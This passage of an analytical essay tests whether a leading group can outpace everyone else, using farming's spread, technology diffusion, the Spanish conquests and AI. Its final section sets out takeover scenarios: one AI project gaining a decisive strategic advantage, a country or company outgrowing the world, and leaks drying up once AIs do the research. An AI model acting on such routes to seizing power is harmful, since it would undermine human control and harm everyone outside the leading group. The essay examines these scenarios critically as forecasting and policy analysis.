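Hanson's figure of a few thousand ancestors also leaves out the Neanderthals, who contributed about 2% of the DNA of people whose recent ancestors came from outside Africa. That small share could mean that modern humans displaced nearly all of them, or only that there were few Neanderthals to begin with, since a small population can be absorbed into a larger one without being worse at anything. If 2,000 Neanderthals had merged with 98,000 modern humans and everyone had had the same number of children, their descendants would also have about 2% Neanderthal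 DNA. Natural selection seems to have removed some of that DNA later, so the original share was probably higher.

Another difficulty is that part of the decline in Hanson's table may only reflect how recent the later transitions are. In any population, some people have many descendants and others have none, partly by luck. After enough generations, everyone alive gets their genes from a small fraction of the original population, even if no group had an advantage. A transition that began two million years ago has had 10,000 times as long for this to happen as one that began 200 years ago.

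### Did farmers replace foragers or teach them?

The spread of farming is a better test, because farmers and foragers belonged to the same species and could certainly have learned from one another. Archaeologists argued for decades over whether migrants brought farming to Europe or neighbours learned it from each other. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion of Neolithic farmers across continental Europe* (2025) explains that opinion shifted towards migration when a study of ancient DNA found large genetic differences between central Europe's foragers and its first farmers.

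Hanson took his estimate of 20–50% from reports published before anyone had sequenced a whole ancient human genome, and it now looks much too low for Europe. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) puts the farmers' share of ancestry at about 80% after they had mixed with local foragers. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* (2025) found 70–100% among early farmers in Germany. Later farmers at four sites there averaged 35% forager ancestry, because farming communities gradually absorbed the remaining foragers. The farmers' share is lower in most of Europe today, mainly because herders later migrated there from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Hanson's range therefore fits many living Europeans better than it fits the people who lived just after farming arrived.

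*Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating and limited cultural transmission* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) estimates how much teaching would fit these figures. It simulates farmers spreading from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, across a map of Europe. Each simulated person moves, ages, competes for food and has children, and each forager has a small chance of learning to farm from farmers nearby. It then compares the simulated ancestry with DNA from 618 ancient people.

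The simulations fit best when about one farmer in a thousand converted one forager each year. Earlier estimates, based only on how fast farming spread, allowed rates up to a hundred times as high. Speed is a poor guide to the conversion rate because farming advanced by about a kilometre a year in the simulations with or without a little teaching. At the best-fitting rate, learning made the advance only about 0.5% faster. Marriages between farmers and foragers must also have been rare, at less than 3% of the total, since the child of a mixed couple would have preserved forager ancestry just as a convert would.

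Ancestry, by contrast, depended heavily on how often farmers taught foragers to farm. When more than about three farmers in a thousand converted a forager each year, farmer ancestry fell below half across most of the simulated landscape. The converts' children also farmed, and these families moved with the advancing frontier, where new land gave them more room to grow. The foragers' genes could therefore survive even when agriculture spread mainly through growth in the number of farmers rather than through learning.

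This means that the survival of local ancestry does not show that most locals learned the new way of life. LaPolice and colleagues apply this warning to the Bell Beaker culture, named for its pottery. It spread between Iberia and central Europe about 4,500 years ago with little change in ancestry, which archaeologists have often taken as evidence of copying. But when it reached Britain, newcomers replaced nearly the whole gene pool.

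The estimate of one in a thousand is uncertain because nobody knows how far prehistoric people usually moved in a year. The simulation also cannot distinguish foragers who chose to farm from those forced to by farmers. The estimate is also an average. Foragers and farmers lived side by side for centuries in the Iron Gates gorge on the Danube, and some late farmers at one German site had up to 85% forager ancestry. Still, the estimate stayed close to one in a thousand when the team changed the map, the death rates and the routes that farmers took.

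### Where foragers did adopt farming

Things went differently on the coast from which farming entered Europe. Koptekin and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Anatolia*, studied 30 new ancient genomes from Turkey along with hundreds of published ones. The oldest came from a person who lived at Girmeler, in the south-west, in about 7700 BC. People there lived in one place, made lime-plaster floors and used sickle blades, much like villagers further east. But this person had no detectable ancestry from the east, so local people had apparently adopted parts of the new way of life through contact with their neighbours.

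One genome can't show that nobody had moved. *The genomic footprints of migration* (2025) points out that ancestry studies miss migrants who resembled the locals genetically or left no children. A few visitors could have taught people at Girmeler and then gone home. This matters little for the spread of knowledge, since the locals would still have learned from someone else without being displaced.

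From about 7000 BC, people from further east joined the descendants of local foragers in new farming villages. The locals contributed between 28% and 53% of the ancestry in most of these villages, so neither group replaced the other. But the team found no sign that farmers who crossed into Greece mixed further with foragers there. Their method should have detected a Greek forager contribution of 10% or more of the ancestry. This result is tentative, because nobody has yet sequenced the DNA of people who lived in Greece before farming.

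Koptekin and colleagues also tested whether villages with similar ancestry had similar customs. They compared 58 features, including house shapes, pottery and burials, across 16 villages. Villages close together had more in common, with a correlation of 0.49 between distance and cultural difference (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Once the team allowed for distance, the correlation between genetic and cultural difference was about zero. Ideas had spread between neighbours whether or not they were related. The records cover several centuries at each village, so the comparison could miss faster changes, but it gives little support to the assumption that each culture belonged to one people.

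Farming therefore spread almost entirely by adoption in some places, by a mixture of adoption and migration in others, and mostly by displacement across much of Europe. This happened within a few thousand years among people with the same ability to share ideas, so the difference must have come from local conditions. One was likely how quickly the newcomers could multiply. LaPolice and colleagues assume that land supported twenty times as many people under farming as under foraging, so a small group of migrants could soon outnumber the locals. Foragers also needed more than the idea of farming to take it up. They needed seed, animals, land and perhaps several years of help, all of which the farmers controlled.

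### What the industrial figure measures

The industrial revolution is the only case in which Hanson found little displacement. His 4% figure counts only people living in Western Europe, not the descendants of emigrants. If half a billion people elsewhere had mainly Western European ancestry in 2008, including them would raise the share to about 12% of the world's population, still below the 18% of 1500.

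But descendants are a poor measure of success in an industrial economy. When farmers produced more food, they usually raised more children. Industrial societies did the same at first, but their birth rates fell as they grew richer. A country can therefore pull far ahead in technology while its share of the world's population shrinks. Hanson noted that Western Europe had gained more in output than in descendants, and the income gap that opened between industrial countries and the rest lasted a long time.

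The figures for farming and industry also measure different things. For farming, Hanson asked what share of people in a newly farmed region descended from the incomers, but for industry he asked how one region's share of the world had changed. If we ask the farming question about industry, the answers vary just as widely. Japan industrialised with almost no Western European ancestry, while most Australians have a great deal. The industry count also starts in 1500, so it includes the effects of the conquest of the Americas, much of which took place before the industrial revolution.

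### How much four transitions can show

The newer evidence only roughly supports Hanson's order. Brains and human culture still seem to have led to more displacement than industry did, but the displacement caused by Europe's early farmers now looks closer to that caused by the first humans than to that caused by the first factory owners. Most of the decline in displacement would then have come between farming and industry, and falling birth rates could account for much of it.

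Even a clear order would be weak evidence. If the first two transitions tie for the most displacement, the four would fall in Hanson's order by chance one time in 12, which is too often to be convincing. He also used a different measure for almost every transition. The list of transitions is open to dispute too. IEEE Spectrum says the next one would be at least the third and perhaps the fifth, depending on how you count.

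Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. According to Sotala, he thought an outside view worked for events that resemble earlier ones, but he preferred to reason loosely from causes about something entirely new, such as a mind that can redesign itself. Hanson had expected this reply and warned that people nearly always find reasons why their own case is an exception. He pointed to those who had believed the old rules did not apply to internet companies. Both have a point, but four loosely measured cases are too few to show whether a fifth would be an exception.

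The evidence supports Hanson's explanation better than it supports his trend. Where people could and did learn an innovation, as in western Anatolia, they remained a large part of the later population. Where they could not learn it, or where its holders multiplied faster than others learned, they largely disappeared. In Neolithic Europe, both groups were capable of sharing ideas, but the leading group still displaced the other because little sharing took place before the leader's growth left the other group no room.

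## Gaps between countries that have lasted

Average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who counted Japan as Western. The gap grew even though machines, books and engineers could cross borders, and even though industrial countries mostly did not displace their neighbours as Europe's first farmers had.

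### How long countries waited

Perhaps the gaps lasted because new technology took too long to arrive. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied the spread of 15 technologies, including steamships, railways and the internet, across 166 countries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

They inferred these dates from how the use of each technology grew. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. In the earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), they date steam and motor ships from 1788 and their adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The data cover only each country's own merchant fleet, so Nigeria's date is late even though steamships had been calling at its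 ports for about a century by then.

About a third of the estimates were implausible or too imprecise to use, in some cases because civil war or decolonisation had disrupted the usual pattern. Poor countries also had fewer usable estimates for old technologies, which may make their lags look shorter than they were.

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has been shrinking for two centuries. It was about four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. Comin and Hobijn calculated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries. Large income gaps could therefore remain even between countries that all have the same technologies.

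### Having a technology but using it less

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the adoption lag from the intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology after adopting it. For example, two countries may both have adopted the telephone, with one telephone per hundred people in the first and fifty in the second. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and accounted for richer economies buying more of everything.

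The table shows what their fitted trends imply for technologies invented at different times.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

Non-Western countries once adopted new technologies 42 years later than Western ones, but that lag shrank to about three years. However, they used newer technologies less intensively, relative to the West, than older ones. Individual technologies vary a lot around this trend. The average country used mechanical spindles 83% as intensively as Western countries did, but cars only 27% as intensively.

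Two countries' incomes can diverge even if they get a technology at the same time, because one may use it more widely. Suppose two farming countries start with the same output per farmer and get tractors in the same year, and a tractor multiplies a farmer's output by five. If 80% of farmers in one country use tractors and 10% in the other, average output rises to 4.2 times its old level in the first country and 1.4 times in the second. The first is now three times as productive.

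Comin and Mestieri put their trends into a model of economic growth to see how much of the actual divergence the model could reproduce. They started it with a sudden acceleration in invention in 1765 to represent the industrial revolution.

| What happens to lags and intensity | Growth of the income gap between the West and the rest, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Both stay at their early levels | 2.1 times |
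| Lags shrink, but relative intensity stays the same | Almost none |
| Relative intensity falls, but lags stay the same | 3.5 times |
| Both change as estimated | 2.95 times |
| Real incomes | 3.9 times |

In the model, long waits for new technologies accounted for about half of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter waits would have brought incomes back together if poorer countries had used the new technologies as intensively, relative to richer countries, as they had used the old ones.

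The model does not explain why they didn't. Comin and Mestieri found no promising answer in the technologies themselves, since newer ones did not generally need more capital. Geography and institutions don't offer an obvious answer either, because geography has hardly changed and institutions have become more alike. Poverty may be part of the cause as well as the result. Where wages are low, for example, a farmer may sensibly hire workers instead of buying a tractor. If poverty does reduce the use of technology, the simulation overstates how much of the income gap comes from technology.

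Comin and Mestieri's study doesn't show permanent outpacing either. They assumed that all countries eventually grow at the same rate, and in their model countries nearly do so by 2100. The income ratio would then stop growing but stay high. Because this result follows from the assumption, the study can't show whether real gaps will stop growing.

Differences between countries in their use of a technology tend to shrink as it ages. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converged by about 4% a year in their use of a typical technology, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. But the same countries tended to lead in one technology after another. A country can therefore be catching up in the technologies it already uses while falling behind in new ones.

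### Do mobile networks break the pattern?

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies. The average lag was 41 years, and developing countries used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced countries. For technologies invented before 1990, the intensity gap was again wider for newer inventions, although it grew more slowly than Comin and Mestieri had estimated.

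Mobile networks have clearly spread quickly, but the evidence that poorer countries now use new technology as intensively as rich ones is weak. Developing countries' intensity was 110% of the advanced level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, which seemed to reverse the earlier pattern. But these figures count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Coverage can't exceed the whole population, so latecomers are bound to catch up eventually. Because the method adjusts for income, a poor country that covers everyone probably scores higher than a rich one that does the same. The averages for mobile phones and the internet were only 43% and 44%.

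All these studies measure the use of technology, not the ability to make or improve it. A country can cover its population with 4G while importing every transmitter, so it may lag by a few years in using mobile networks but by decades in designing them.

### Technology in 1500 and income today

Some gaps may be far older than industrialization. *Was the Wealth of Nations determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) records which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500 in the places that became today's countries. Places that were ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next, and technology in 1500 was strongly associated with income today.

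The distant past may still predict today's incomes only weakly, even if the correlation at each step is strong. If the correlation at each of the three steps were 0.7, and only the previous step mattered, the correlation between 1000 BC and today would be 0.34, which would account for about 12% of the variation in income.

Comin and colleagues think the pattern fits a model in which each technology a society adopts makes the next one easier to adopt. For example, a society that already works iron and builds good roads has less to add before it can use a steam engine. This cumulative advantage would help explain why the same countries keep adopting new technologies first.

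The result depends on whether we follow places or people, because a place can catch up without its original people doing so. North America and Australia had few of the listed technologies in 1500 and are rich now, mostly because settlers brought technology with them and displaced or outnumbered the earlier inhabitants. EconLog (2016), discussing this research, notes that early farming and government predict modern prosperity only if researchers trace people's ancestry instead of their location.

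The economist Morgan Kelly has a more basic objection to studies of this kind. Belgium and the Netherlands had similar technology in 1500 and have similar incomes now, but they are not two independent pieces of evidence, because neighbours resemble each other for many reasons. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly generated random data in which nearby places had similar values, and found that one meaningless variable often appeared to predict another. In *Understanding Persistence*, he reports that when he checked 25 well-known studies for such patterns, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half and most of the results were no longer statistically significant.

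The link between 1500 and today is open to the same doubt, since most of the leading societies of 1500 were close together in Europe and Asia. Leads have probably tended to persist, but there are far fewer independent cases than countries.

### Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests show how much damage a gap can do before the group that is behind has time to learn. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, killing thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants without losing a man. The Spanish had steel weapons and armour, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and their opponents had none of these.

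Readers debated these conquests in the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 post by KatjaGrace for an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One cited them as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. The commenter argued that a few hundred men had conquered millions twice, which suggested it was not a fluke. Others replied that the Spanish owed much to disease, taking rulers hostage and the many local rebels who joined them.

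The history supports much of that reply, especially for Mexico. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. Cortés had already gained several hundred soldiers by winning over a Spanish force sent from Cuba to arrest him. He returned with tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Aztec rule. By then smallpox had swept through the capital and killed the new emperor. In Peru, Atahualpa had only just won a civil war with his brother, and many on the defeated side welcomed the Spanish.

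Technology mattered more at Cajamarca, where disease did not decide the fighting and Pizarro had few allies. It also helps explain why so many local groups thought the Spanish were worth joining. But similar weapons did not let the Portuguese conquer the large states of inland Africa in the same century. Disease killed the Europeans there, and many Africans already had iron weapons and, in some regions, horses. Superior technology probably let a few hundred Spaniards win battles they would otherwise have lost, while epidemics and local allies enabled them to turn those victories into control of an empire.

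The Incas did begin to learn. When Manco Inca rebelled in 1536, his forces besieged Cusco for months, and some were soon fighting with captured weapons and riding captured horses. But the Spanish already held the main cities and were receiving reinforcements. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no single ruler to capture, and they had longer to adapt. They became skilled cavalry and kept most of their territory until the nineteenth century.

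Like Europe's first farmers, the Spanish got permanent results from a temporary lead, because they needed it only until they had taken the Inca capital and most of the resources the Incas would have needed to catch up.

### Leads that changed hands

Even so, no country has kept the overall lead in technology. China was probably the most advanced large society in the eleventh century, when its people were already using printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. Britain had overtaken it by the eighteenth century at the latest, and the United States overtook Britain about a century after that. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, as Forethought notes, but it is now about 3%.

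East Asia provides the best evidence that a country can catch up after lagging for a long time. In 1870, Japan's income per person was 42% of the average for the now-rich countries that Comin and Hobijn used for comparison. It reached 56% by 1920 and was 26% above the average by 1980. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but adopted twentieth-century technologies sooner than most rich countries.

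Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan changed even faster. They often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but adopted later ones about as quickly as rich countries. Latin America adopted early technologies sooner than average but later ones more slowly. A country's rank is therefore less fixed than the long-run correlations might suggest. However, shorter lags may partly have resulted from growth, since a country that is getting richer can afford new equipment sooner.

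China's income per person fell further behind America's for well over a century, but by 2022 it had risen to about a third of the American level. A gap between countries can therefore last for many generations without being permanent.

### Are poor countries catching up now?

Until the 1990s, economists found that poor countries on average grew no faster than rich ones. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian argued in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021) that this had changed in the mid-1990s. "Unconditional" means that poorer countries grew faster on average even when economists don't adjust for differences in education or government. Fink and colleagues note that the change came from both faster growth in poor countries and slower growth in rich ones.

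Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You reached a similar conclusion in *Converging to Convergence* (2022). They estimated that incomes diverged by about 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, then converged by about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, a country with a quarter of the leader's income would need about a century to reach half.

More recent figures are less encouraging. In early 2025, the World Bank said that income per person in developing countries other than China and India had grown about half a percentage point a year more slowly than in rich countries since 2014. Its January 2026 *Global Economic Prospects* reports that about one in four developing countries was poorer at the end of 2025 than in 2019, while nearly all advanced economies were richer.

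These figures do not directly contradict the earlier studies, because those studies counted every country equally, while group totals depend mostly on the largest economies. The pandemic and the wars of the 2020s may also be temporary setbacks. But the claim that poor countries are generally catching up is based mainly on data from before 2020. China and India are still gaining, and they have more than a third of the world's people, so a typical person in a developing country may be catching up even if a typical developing country is not.

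### Copying modern weapons

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give a reason to think copying has become harder. Modern weapons have so many interdependent parts that a small error in one can ruin the whole weapon. A rival with stolen plans still needs specialised factories and tacit knowledge like that of the scientists who built the TEA laser.

In 1906, Britain brought into service HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had its own version about three years later. China took longer to follow the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. Its closest equivalent, the J-20, came about 12 years later and at first relied on Russian engines, even though Chinese spies had stolen American aircraft designs.

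However, Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers in 1906, while China in 2005 was still fairly poor and had far less experience of building advanced aircraft. Some of the longer delay may reflect how far behind China started rather than how complex the fighter was.

China has since narrowed the gap. By 2021 it was fitting Chinese engines to the J-20, and in late 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. In 2025 it commissioned an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults, which only the newest American carriers had. Nobody outside China knows how well most of this equipment would perform in a war. The one partial test came in May 2025, when, according to American officials who spoke to Reuters, a Chinese-made J-10 flown by Pakistan shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafale fighters. The result of a single battle also depends on pilots, radar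 and tactics, but this one suggests that complexity had delayed China's progress without preventing it.

### Leading firms and the rest

Knowledge may also be spreading more slowly between firms. *The Best versus the Rest* (Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, 2016) compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the rest across 24 countries. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker grew by 2.8% a year in the leading manufacturers and 0.6% in the others. In services, the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. Over 12 years, these rates would widen the gap in output per worker by about 30% in manufacturing and almost 50% in services.

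The team chose the top 5% afresh each year, so the same firms did not necessarily stay there. The leading group can pull away even while its members change, just as countries have replaced one another in the lead. Some of the gap may come from higher prices instead of better methods, because a firm with little competition can charge more and so appear more productive. The gap widened more in services where governments had done less to open markets to competition, which suggests that policy has some influence on it.

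Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates looked for a common cause of the fall in new firms and the rise in profits in the United States. They built a model of competition between leading firms and followers, then tested which change best reproduced these trends together. A slowdown in the spread of knowledge from leaders to followers fit best. They also noted that the largest patent holders own a growing share of patents, which may make it harder for smaller rivals to build on what they learn. But nobody has measured the slowdown directly, and another cause might fit better in a different model of competition.

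## Whether one AI project could pull away

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build an AI much more capable than people would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it take over the world. He thought this depended mainly on how long the AI took to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took a few days, the first project would probably finish before the second had started the same transition. If it took decades, many projects would be going through the transition at once, and ideas would have time to spread between them. If it took months or a few years, he thought the first project might or might not gain such a lead.

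How much a lead matters therefore depends on how long the rise in AI capability takes. If it takes three months, a project that is six months ahead will finish before any rival starts. If it takes ten years, the project's rivals will be close behind throughout.

### Could AIs trade what they learn?

Because Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have very different designs, he also doubted that their AIs could trade what they had learned. Each would store its knowledge in its own form, so an AI could share a discovery with copies of itself, but a rival's AI would have to work it out again. An improvement would spread through the growth of the AI that had it, much as the wolf's gene for better hearing spreads through its descendants.

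Hanson, who expected designs to converge, replied that projects with a common design could swap improvements and would together outgrow any project that kept to its own design.

Both were partly right. A neural network's parameters only make sense together, and two networks trained separately store the same skill in different ways. Developers have had some success merging networks that began as copies of the same one, but they can't usually extract a skill from one company's model and put it into another's. They don't need to, because language models read and write text, so one can learn from another's answers whatever their designs. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the replies. Text, which existed long before AI, has turned out to be the shared standard that Hanson expected.

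### A gradual route to a large lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI improved gradually. Many people who expected gradual improvement had concluded the opposite. Kokotajlo supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

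Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead without inventing faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

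The military comparison is open to doubt. One reader pointed out that when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, it failed to get the political result it wanted even though its opponents were mostly using weapons left over from a war that had ended in 1989. Kokotajlo himself found a more serious problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he admitted to a "big mistake" in confusing a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

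Suppose a field produces 10 important ideas a year, and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If conquering the world takes a thirty-year lead, the leader needs 300 secret ideas. Progress then becomes ten times faster, at 100 ideas a year. A three-year lead is now enough, as Kokotajlo argued, but it still takes 300 secret ideas. The leader's 30 now put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it needs ten times as many.

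One AI project could pull away if every project kept all its ideas to itself and advanced in proportion to what it knew. The leader's knowledge would then grow fast enough to keep it the same length of time ahead. But if the leader discovers only 10% of the ideas it uses and gets the rest from public research, the public ideas speed up its followers just as much, and its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

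He called his original argument wrong but kept the conclusion. He still thought a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. He gave no calculation for that figure, and one company might never do that much of the research.

Other critics of the 2019 argument focused on money. A project needs chips, electricity and data from the rest of the economy, and selling its technology helps to pay for them. If AI made the economy grow very quickly, rivals that sold their products could soon outspend a project that kept its technology to itself, even one with rich investors. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies often survive for years without a profit. Another reader suggested that a project could sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies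 now do roughly this, but rivals can train their own models on the answers these companies sell.

### What it would take to outgrow the world

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson considered a world in which AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, which would produce more output. Its growth would therefore become superexponential, and its lead could widen.

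To outgrow everyone else, a country or group of countries needs more than half of world output. Otherwise, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Davidson thought a lead in AI might take the United States past half on its own, since a rise in its share like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring it to about 70%.

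No country makes everything it needs, though. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, whose methods the United States would have to rediscover if it cut itself off. Davidson imagined that a sudden break might reduce every country's output by two-thirds. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms. This argument assumes that every country would lose about the same share of its output, but a leader that depended on a few foreign factories could lose more than the countries that owned them.

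Davidson was least sure about diffusion. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and skilled workers are. Their AIs would, for example, tell German workers how to build new kinds of robots in German factories, which would be a very effective way for Germany to learn the technology. The companies would lose a great deal of revenue if they stopped selling abroad, so they would not stop by themselves. He saw two ways the sales might be stopped. A small group might seize power and try to dominate the world, or a bloc of allies might extend today's chip export controls in order to outgrow its authoritarian rivals.

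Members of such a bloc might also fear being left behind next. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. Davidson thought a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could prevent a breakaway.

Davidson thought it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. Everyone else has about $400 trillion of that capital. Suppose the company started with $1 trillion of equipment that could build copies of itself. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after such AI arrives, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after nine months. If the equipment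 doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion by then. He later added that faster doubling seemed more likely if AI had first greatly improved itself. A company would also find it easier than a country to turn down sales that helped its rivals.

### Would leaks dry up?

Some readers of the essay thought Davidson had overestimated diffusion. One argued that leaks would become much rarer once AIs did the research, because no employees would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. It should be easier to stop a company's AIs from leaking secrets than to stop a whole industry of people. A company with better AI should also be better at keeping hackers out.

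Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would probably decline, but he doubted that they accounted for much of the diffusion in AI so far, because companies reveal more by selling products and announcing results. He also expected followers to use AI to copy the leader's products. The reader replied that this would work only if their AI was nearly as good as the leader's. If the leader's research were running at 100 times the normal speed, AIs six months behind might not work out how a product was made until it was obsolete. Davidson agreed this was plausible, but noted that followers could catch up later if AI progress slowed while building factories and robots would still take years.

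Replacing staff with AIs also changes what a thief could get. The laboratories that copied the TEA laser had to learn from people who had built one, because so much of the knowledge was tacit. A trained AI model is a set of files, and someone who copied them would get its skills, including any that its developers could not explain. A project that uses AIs to do its research therefore has fewer people who might betray it, but it could lose far more in a single theft. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

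### How far behind are the followers?

The best measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long ago the first better model had come out. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

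Four months is generous to open models, because scores are uncertain and this method counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap represents about seven months of progress.

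These figures measure the gap between closed and open models, not between the leading project and its nearest rival. The table shows some scores from the index in May 2026 and converts each gap into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Score | Months behind the top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April | 159.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February | 156.6 | 2 |
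| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April | 156.2 | 3 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April | 155.1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | 20 April | 151.6 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Alibaba | 20 April | 150.2 | 8 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top four overlap, so it isn't certain that OpenAI was ahead. No project had publicly pulled away. The Chinese models were further behind, but Kimi K2.6 was already slightly better than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

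The gap may be wider than these scores suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. But outside companies often run the open models for private tests and may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

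In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. It put the gap for earlier open models at six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at these tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

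Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on one test of finding known flaws, beating the Anthropic and OpenAI models it was compared with, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But a single test can mislead, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a combined measure of cyber ability. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, so the lag seems fairly similar across quite different skills.

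These estimates don't show that the lag keeps growing. The overall lag rose from three months to four, but the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months. The cyber estimates fell and then rose slightly, but they used different methods. There is also little sign that followers are catching up completely. They seem to be between four months and a year behind, which would be a modest gap at today's pace but could be huge if progress became much faster.

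### How rivals have kept up

Until a few years ago, the leading laboratories published most of their methods. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its GPT models the following year. Companies have since become more secretive, but rivals can still learn a lot from what they announce.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model and hid most of the reasoning from users, but it published a graph showing that o1 got better results when it used more computing power for reasoning. Forethought argues that even this limited disclosure made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released the full version, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. Like Sequoyah, its engineers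 knew that the problem had a solution and roughly what it looked like.

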